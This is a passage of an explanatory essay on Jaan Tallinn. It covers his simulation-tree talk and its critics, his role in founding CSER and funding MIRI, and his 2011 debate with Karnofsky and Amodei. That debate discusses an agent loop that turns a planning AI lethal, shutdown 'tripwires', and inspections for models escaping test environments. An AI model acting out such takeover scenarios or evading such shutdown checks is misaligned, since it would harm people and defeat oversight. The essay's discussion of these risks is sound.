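Another commenter replied that origins matter to anyone who wants to know which other superintelligences they might run into. *Our Reality*, a later post about a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips, develops a similar idea. Far fewer kinds of mind could evolve biologically than could exist artificially, so it makes sense for the machine to simulate the evolved minds first and see what they build. It could then estimate how many resources to devote to defence, or which rivals it could trade with before they met.

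The first commenter suspected that Tallinn was thinking of acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each predicts that the other will do the same. This may be closer to what Tallinn's argument needs than conversation. Acausal trade requires good predictions of a distant mind but no wish for company, so it is a more plausible motive than loneliness for a machine whose goals may be nothing like ours.

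These are reasons to run some simulations of people, but they don't show that such simulations outnumber the experiences of superintelligences, which might last far longer once the search had found them. Tallinn can avoid this comparison because his imaginary highway contains only human experiences. But then he can't also argue that our time is rare because a trillion trillion times as much history follows the singularity, unless humans or their descendants experience that history. Among humans so far, our position is quite ordinary and doesn't need a multiverse to explain it. On a common estimate, about 117 billion people have ever been born and some 8 billion are alive now, or roughly one in fifteen.

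### Evidence from inside a simulation

The conclusion of Tallinn's argument weakens the evidence for its premises, which he drew from observations of the world. Cosmic background radiation suggested a huge universe, and the growth of computers suggested an intelligence explosion. If we live in a simulation, however, these observations describe the simulation, and the universe of whoever runs it may have different physics and other kinds of computer.

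Bostrom had answered this by considering two cases. If we are simulated, then simulations are possible and the conclusion is true. If we are not, our evidence is sound and the simulation argument goes through. Carlsmith finds the second half confused, because someone who is not in a simulation would be mistaken if they concluded that they were. He also thinks it would take some luck for simulated scientists to have an accurate picture of a universe they had never observed.

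Tallinn's model makes that luck more likely than most versions do. Its superintelligences want to find minds that could really exist elsewhere, so they have a reason to simulate the physics of real places accurately. That makes the argument consistent, but it doesn't help someone who doubts the model.

Carlsmith prefers a simulation argument that rests on what you should have believed before making any observations, rather than on evidence about computing power. Suppose, in his example, that a world contains one original twenty-first century and nine realistic simulations of it, and that a particular bookshelf exists in only one of the ten. Before looking, you would have no more reason to expect the shelf in the original than in any of the simulations. If you then find yourself sitting next to it, you should assign a probability of no more than 10 per cent to being in the original. Armstrong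 had reached the same conclusion in a different way.

But this reasoning can go too far when it relies on prior probabilities. Even if you had strong evidence that simulations are impossible, a vast civilisation might be simulating a huge number of people who all have exactly that evidence. Unless you thought such a civilisation extraordinarily unlikely, you could conclude from the number of simulated people that you were one of them. Then no observation could count against the argument. Carlsmith compares this to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth handing it over. For this reason, he remains wary of simulation arguments, including his own.

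He is even more sceptical of people who suspect they are simulated because they are unusually important, as Fred might. Suppose there are 1,000 complete simulated histories for every real one. A janitor in one of these histories should then already be about 99.9 per cent sure of being simulated. Running another million simulations of a president could raise the president's confidence by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Fred's job adds almost nothing to the case that he is simulated.

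The argument also creates a problem for Tallinn's earlier talk. In 2011 he argued for putting the future first, and much of the case for that depends on our living near the beginning of a civilisation that may become enormous. Carlsmith points out that simulation arguments cast doubt on this assumption. If our world is one branch of a search, it may stop once the searcher has seen the superintelligence at the end. Tallinn's appeal to our physical copies is an answer, but it makes the value of our actions depend on those copies, who are a minority of us.

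### A simpler explanation

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, gave a much shorter answer to "Why now?" a year before Tallinn asked. Shermer spoke at the 2011 summit and wrote about it in *In the Year 9595*, an article for Scientific American. His "baloney-detection alarm" goes off whenever a prophet expects the biggest event in human history to happen in the prophet's own lifetime, and he would like, for once, to hear someone predict it for the year 7510.

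Shermer appeals to the Copernican principle that we are not special, and Tallinn starts from nearly the same idea. Both find it suspicious that we should be alive at the most important moment in history. Shermer concludes that this moment isn't so important, while Tallinn proposes a universe in which such moments are common. In terms of Salamon's lottery, both think we have misread the rules. Shermer's correction assumes much less, since people have often wrongly expected the end of the world in their own time, while nobody has ever observed a simulation tree.

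Shermer's suspicion of prophets was reasonable, but it cannot settle the matter. If a singularity ever happens, some generation will live just before it, and that generation would be wrong to follow a rule of never believing such forecasts. The direct evidence about AI matters more, and Shermer judged it badly, so his own forecast was no safer than those he doubted. He thought that machines were centuries away from matching human intelligence, partly because scientists could not explain how even a roundworm "thinks" from a complete wiring diagram of its nervous system. Developers did not need that understanding to create the language models that now write software, which they trained on large amounts of data.

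### Reactions in San Francisco and London

Vinge spoke later on the same day as Tallinn. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (Vinge, 2012), he called the situations that Tallinn and Hanson had explored "seriously strange" and doubted that anyone had talked about them before 1970. He expected the coming years to bring more ideas that "come close to being something new under the sun". He thought the two talks supported his old claim that a world with superhuman minds would be unintelligible to us, even if a friend could visit it and report back. That claim is awkward for Tallinn, whose tree depends on a guess about what such minds would want.

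Tallinn and Hanson repeated their talks at Birkbeck College in London on 15 December 2012. The announcement, *Singularity Saturday, with Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson*, embellished Vinge's remark, saying he had called the talks refutations of the saying that there is nothing new under the sun. At the free three-hour meeting, Tallinn had 85 minutes, nearly three times as long as in San Francisco. Hanson (2012), in *Em Econ, London Style*, recommended the meeting to his readers and called Tallinn "provocative". He later added links to slides and to what he described as bad audio from the talk. The comments below his post are about forecasting and computer chips, not the simulation tree.

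Discover named Tallinn's "congenial" cartoon, along with a talk by the young researcher Laura Deming, as closest to the spirit of the summit. Reactions on LessWrong were more mixed. One commenter complained that Tallinn had spent the whole talk arguing for deism, belief in a creator who leaves the world to run by itself, and invited other unbelievers to find the mistake. The comparison is fair up to a point, since a superintelligence running the tree would have made our world. But that superintelligence would itself be a product of physics and programming, and disliking the conclusion doesn't show which premise is wrong.

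Most of these people already belonged to the same circle. Armstrong, Hanson and Vinge are on MIRI's list of speakers at the 2012 summit. Tallinn ended by thanking Vassar, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researchers Carl Shulman and Justin Shovelain for the work and personal guidance behind the talk, and said that most of them were in the room. Ten years later, Carlsmith also thanked Bostrom and Shulman in his thesis. Shermer was the clearest outsider, and he wrote his column months before Tallinn gave the talk.

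## How are the talks connected to the founding of CSER and the funding of MIRI?

Tallinn was supporting the Singularity Institute before he spoke at either summit. The Lifeboat Foundation lists him among the institute's ten largest donors from 2010. He met Huw Price, the philosopher who brought CSER's founders together, about six weeks before the 2011 talk in New York. That meeting did not lead to the talk, since Tallinn had told Karnofsky in June that he expected to present at the October summit.

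| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2010 | Tallinn and another donor offer to match gifts to the Singularity Institute |
| May to June 2011 | Tallinn debates the institute's value with Karnofsky |
| 30 August 2011 | Tallinn speaks in Copenhagen, where he meets Price |
| October 2011 | First summit talk, New York |
| February 2012 | "Intelligence Stairway" lecture in Cambridge |
| August 2012 | Price and Tallinn publish an article together |
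| October 2012 | "Why Now?", San Francisco |
| 25 November 2012 | Cambridge announces the plan for CSER |

### A taxi in Copenhagen

The Copenhagen meeting was a conference of FQXi, an institute that funds research on the foundations of physics. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder described Tallinn's talk on her blog the next day, in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Tallinn had no doubt that people would soon create an AI superior to themselves, and he was concerned that it would wipe out humanity.

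Hossenfelder expected it to take much longer. She thought the hard part would be building something that runs as stably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. She also doubted that a truly intelligent species would destroy life without a reason, because life takes so much time and resources to create. She advised making the AI "really intelligent". She did not see why human extinction should bother her if a more intelligent species took over, as long as nobody suffered in the transition.

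One reader replied that a machine that can read Wikipedia in seconds wouldn't take so long to learn about the world, which was a good guess about how language models would later learn. Another described software from a paperclip factory that becomes superintelligent and still values only paperclips. Hossenfelder answered that such a machine would see the benefits of a diverse environment. But an environment can be diverse enough for making paperclips without containing any people, so her answer doesn't remove Tallinn's worry. She granted that he was "raising a good point".

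Price took the worry more seriously. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), Price recalls sharing a taxi with Tallinn and asking what he was working on. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Each caused a little under a quarter of American deaths in 2011, so the comparison implies a very high risk. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of CSER, Price remembers Tallinn feeling more likely to die from AI than from those diseases, but only "in his pessimistic moments". Price gave both accounts more than a year later, and they are better evidence of Tallinn's mood than of a settled estimate.

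Price already knew about the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone "with their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business". Tallinn's background was a good reason to listen to him, but it was weaker evidence that he was right, because building Skype doesn't teach anyone when machines will become smarter than people.

Price seems to have treated it that way. He writes that he hasn't seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, and gives his own argument. Human intelligence is the main source of our power over other species, but biology limits it. For example, a brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy. Technology will probably get round those limits, and Price sees no compelling reason to be confident that we would survive the change in good shape. Some people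 take comfort in the thought that machines will never write philosophy, but Price answers that even an automated furniture factory could be dangerous if it took over resources we need to live.

Some years later, Price told the journalist Richard Sergay that his rough guess, as a non-expert, was that the existential risk from AI this century was between 0 and 10 per cent. He and Tallinn didn't need to agree on the number to found a research centre together. Price credits Tallinn with comparing such work to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even if an accident is unlikely and the belt might not help. The comparison works well for a small research centre, which is cheap, but it would be less convincing as an argument for something as costly as halting AI development.

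### From the taxi to a research centre

Price was moving to Cambridge to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He had been at the University of Sydney until 2011, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Huw Price*. He already knew the Cambridge cosmologist Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College, who had written about catastrophic risks in *Our Final Century* (2003) and paid most attention to biotechnology. Price thought he could act as a catalyst between Rees and Tallinn, and introduced them.

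The "Intelligence Stairway" lectures are more closely connected to CSER than the summit talks are. Tallinn gave one at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, which later agreed to help CSER make contacts in government. He gave another in Sydney, where Price used to live. Price doesn't mention either summit talk in his account of how CSER began, and "Why Now?" came more than a year after the taxi ride.

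The two men first made their case together in CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012), an article dated 5 August on whether we should treat AI like a suspicious package. That year the founders called their plan the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk and promised a prospectus for a full research centre.

The University of Cambridge publicly announced the plan for CSER on 25 November in *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* (2012). Price admitted some of the ideas could seem like science fiction. He thought this was an additional danger because it might keep serious researchers away from real risks, and he hoped Cambridge would give the subject "prominence and academic respectability". Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, was so important to the plan because a donor could not supply these alone.

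The centre had neither premises nor long-term funding when the university made the announcement. About nine months later its acting manager, who came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* that Tallinn's seed donation paid for setting up the centre, a lecture series, workshops, public outreach and staff time spent applying for grants. It also bought part of the manager's time from Oxford. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* calls the gift "generous" but doesn't state the amount.

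The founders hoped that the European Research Council would pay for a first five-year research programme. According to CSER, the application ranked highly but failed in the final round. Two new sponsors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, added to Tallinn's money, and a later grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for five postdoctoral researchers. CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, told Sergay that this support had been "absolutely central" to the centre's recent success. Tallinn's gift therefore mattered most at the beginning, when there was no research programme for a large foundation to support.

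### The gifts to MIRI

Tallinn's earliest dated gift was part of a campaign at the end of 2010. In MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), he and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software company, offered to match other people's donations up to $125,000. MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) reports that donors gave the full amount within a month, so the institute raised $250,000 in total. Neither notice states how much of the match Tallinn paid.

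His reasons were already close to those in his later lectures. He wrote that machines would take over from humans this century and steer history, and that we have "only one shot at getting the transition right". He had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously, so he thought the institute was worth following "across 10 time zones".

Tallinn told Karnofsky in May 2011 that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. Fortune (2020) is probably wrong to trace his concern instead to his early investment in the London AI company DeepMind, which was founded only in 2010.

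Tallinn also gave the institute $100,000 between March 2013 and February 2014, after it had sold the summit and become MIRI. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists about $1.66 million in donations for that period, so he provided about 6 per cent. Peter Thiel gave $250,000, and the programmer Jed McCaleb gave cryptocurrency worth $525,000.

MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Tallinn's total as $1,631,447 on 30 April 2026, which is $546,000 more than the $1,085,447 in an earlier version. Both totals include matching funds, and neither version dates the individual gifts, so they don't show exactly how much he gave before 2013. The earlier total should include the $100,000 from 2013–14, which leaves at most about $985,000 for the years before, and probably much less, because that total also covers later years.

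Tallinn's direct gifts almost equal the $1,627,000 from Thiel's foundation. He has also supported MIRI indirectly by funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which are listed separately at $3,372,000 and $1,101,000. Those sums include other donors' money, so adding them to his total would overstate his contribution.

### The case for and against the institute

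In the 2011 exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about whether such gifts were worthwhile. Karnofsky began by asking whether the institute had produced anything likely to make AI safe. Tallinn admitted that he knew little about its research, and valued it most for having pointed out the problem. He hoped it would develop tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly. He also thought it had enough money for its current work, but that more would help expand the search for answers. His view can therefore be reconciled with his call for donations in New York five months later.

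Tallinn's main reason for giving was the size of the risk. He put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who can't wait for the ideal time to look for a cure. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AGI would arrive within two decades, an estimate Karnofsky did not find unreasonable.

Karnofsky doubted that anybody could do useful work on the problem so early. He compared it to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He expected people equipped with narrow AI to overtake the institute's research long before anyone built an AGI. He also saw few technical credentials in the team, and suggested that it prove itself by developing something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition. Tallinn replied that nobody demands a second use for a cure. That is fair, but a donor still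 needs some way to tell good safety research from bad, and Tallinn could offer only his impression that the team was very intelligent and immersed in the problem.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei thought this assumed far too much understanding of the situation. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they imagined, and attempts to defuse it might set it off. Tallinn answered that intelligence had already transformed the planet, so machines as far above us as we are above insects would surely do so again. This is a good reason to think the stakes are high, but it doesn't answer Amodei's objection, because it doesn't show that the institute knew what kind of machine to prepare for.

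### An AI that only gives directions

Karnofsky's most specific argument was about an AI that works like Google Maps. The user states a goal, and the program predicts the result of each possible action, scores the results against the goal and reports the best plan without acting on it. Google Maps can find a better route than the driver could, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought that an AGI would most likely take this form, because nearly all software so far had done so. The main danger would then be a greedy or malicious user. Research on giving machines friendly goals would be irrelevant, since the program would have no goals of its own.

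Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because someone only had to connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries that action out. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries it for which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The map program still only answers questions, but the two programs together act to kill us. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a program would probably be easy, but he didn't think sensible people would do it until they were very confident it was safe.

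Tallinn also pointed out that if several groups had such systems, each would want to reduce the time its own spent waiting for a human, because the groups would be competing. Karnofsky accepted this but thought it mattered little, because the first group to switch on its system could use it to take control of the world.

They ended by arguing about probabilities. Tallinn said that Karnofsky's conclusion required the first AGI to be of the map kind, to have no harmful side effects, and never to be used to build another kind. If these conditions are independent and each has a probability of 90 per cent, the probability of all three is only 73 per cent. Tallinn put the probability of the whole scenario below 10 per cent. Karnofsky replied that one can make any prediction look unlikely by dividing it into enough conditions, and that the scenario in which the institute's work was useful also depended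 on many questionable assumptions. He was right about that, so counting conditions could not settle the dispute.

Experience since then has settled some of this. Early chatbots based on language models were fairly close to Karnofsky's map, since they produced text that people could use or ignore. In spring 2023, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, hobbyists were running such models in a loop. A short program, which is Tallinn's master program, prompts the model for the next step, carries it out on a computer, returns the result to the model and repeats. This was less trivial than he suggested, because companies had to train models specifically for long tasks before these agents worked well. But he was right about the temptation. People now let agents run code, browse the web and handle email although they know agents make mistakes, because an assistant that acts saves more work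 than one that only advises.

Karnofsky and Amodei were closer to the truth about the institute's research. Today's models did not come from a program that rewrote its own source code overnight. The transformer, one of the main advances behind them, came from Google, as Amodei had suggested might happen. The decision theory for self-modifying machines that Tallinn mentioned in 2011 plays little part in how companies train and monitor their models. But the general problem he wanted people to work on has become more urgent, because a system that takes actions can do harm before anyone has read its plan.

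Karnofsky later helped to found Open Philanthropy, which became MIRI's largest donor. It has given $15.9 million, nearly ten times Tallinn's direct total.

### Later investments, funding and views

Tallinn also invested in companies that build AI. He was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and he led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

His donations grew as well. In 2020 he began a five-year pledge to give each year at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. Tallinn reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview* that the pledge came to $14.4 million for 2021 and that he gave $22 million. For 2024, the last year of the pledge, it came to $42 million. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, Tallinn (2025) reports that his donations funded $51 million in grants that year, and promises at least $10 million for the next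 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

When a reader asked whether he had a plan for spending the rest before AI made money irrelevant, Tallinn said he did not. He called his timelines "quite uncertain" and said that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious what to spend it on. He said he focused on the United States partly because, when he became interested in AI safety, nearly everyone who knew about it lived around San Francisco, with a few more in Oxford.

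The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses independent assessors to recommend grants, expected to distribute $63.64 million in its main round for 2026. Its funders include Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The recommendations include $1,017,000 from Tallinn for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. He has thus funded both a leading AI company and people who want to stop such companies. An early investor may be able to make a company more careful, but the money also helps the company compete.

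That competition seems to concern him more than it did in 2012, when he thought AGI would most likely emerge from a programming bug. On Manifold in 2026, the chapters on the AI race and its politics took up about an hour of a conversation of over an hour and a half. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for rival AI companies that inspect one another under independent supervision. The inspections would take place before a new model's release and look for security failures, such as a leak from the laboratory or a model escaping from its test environment.
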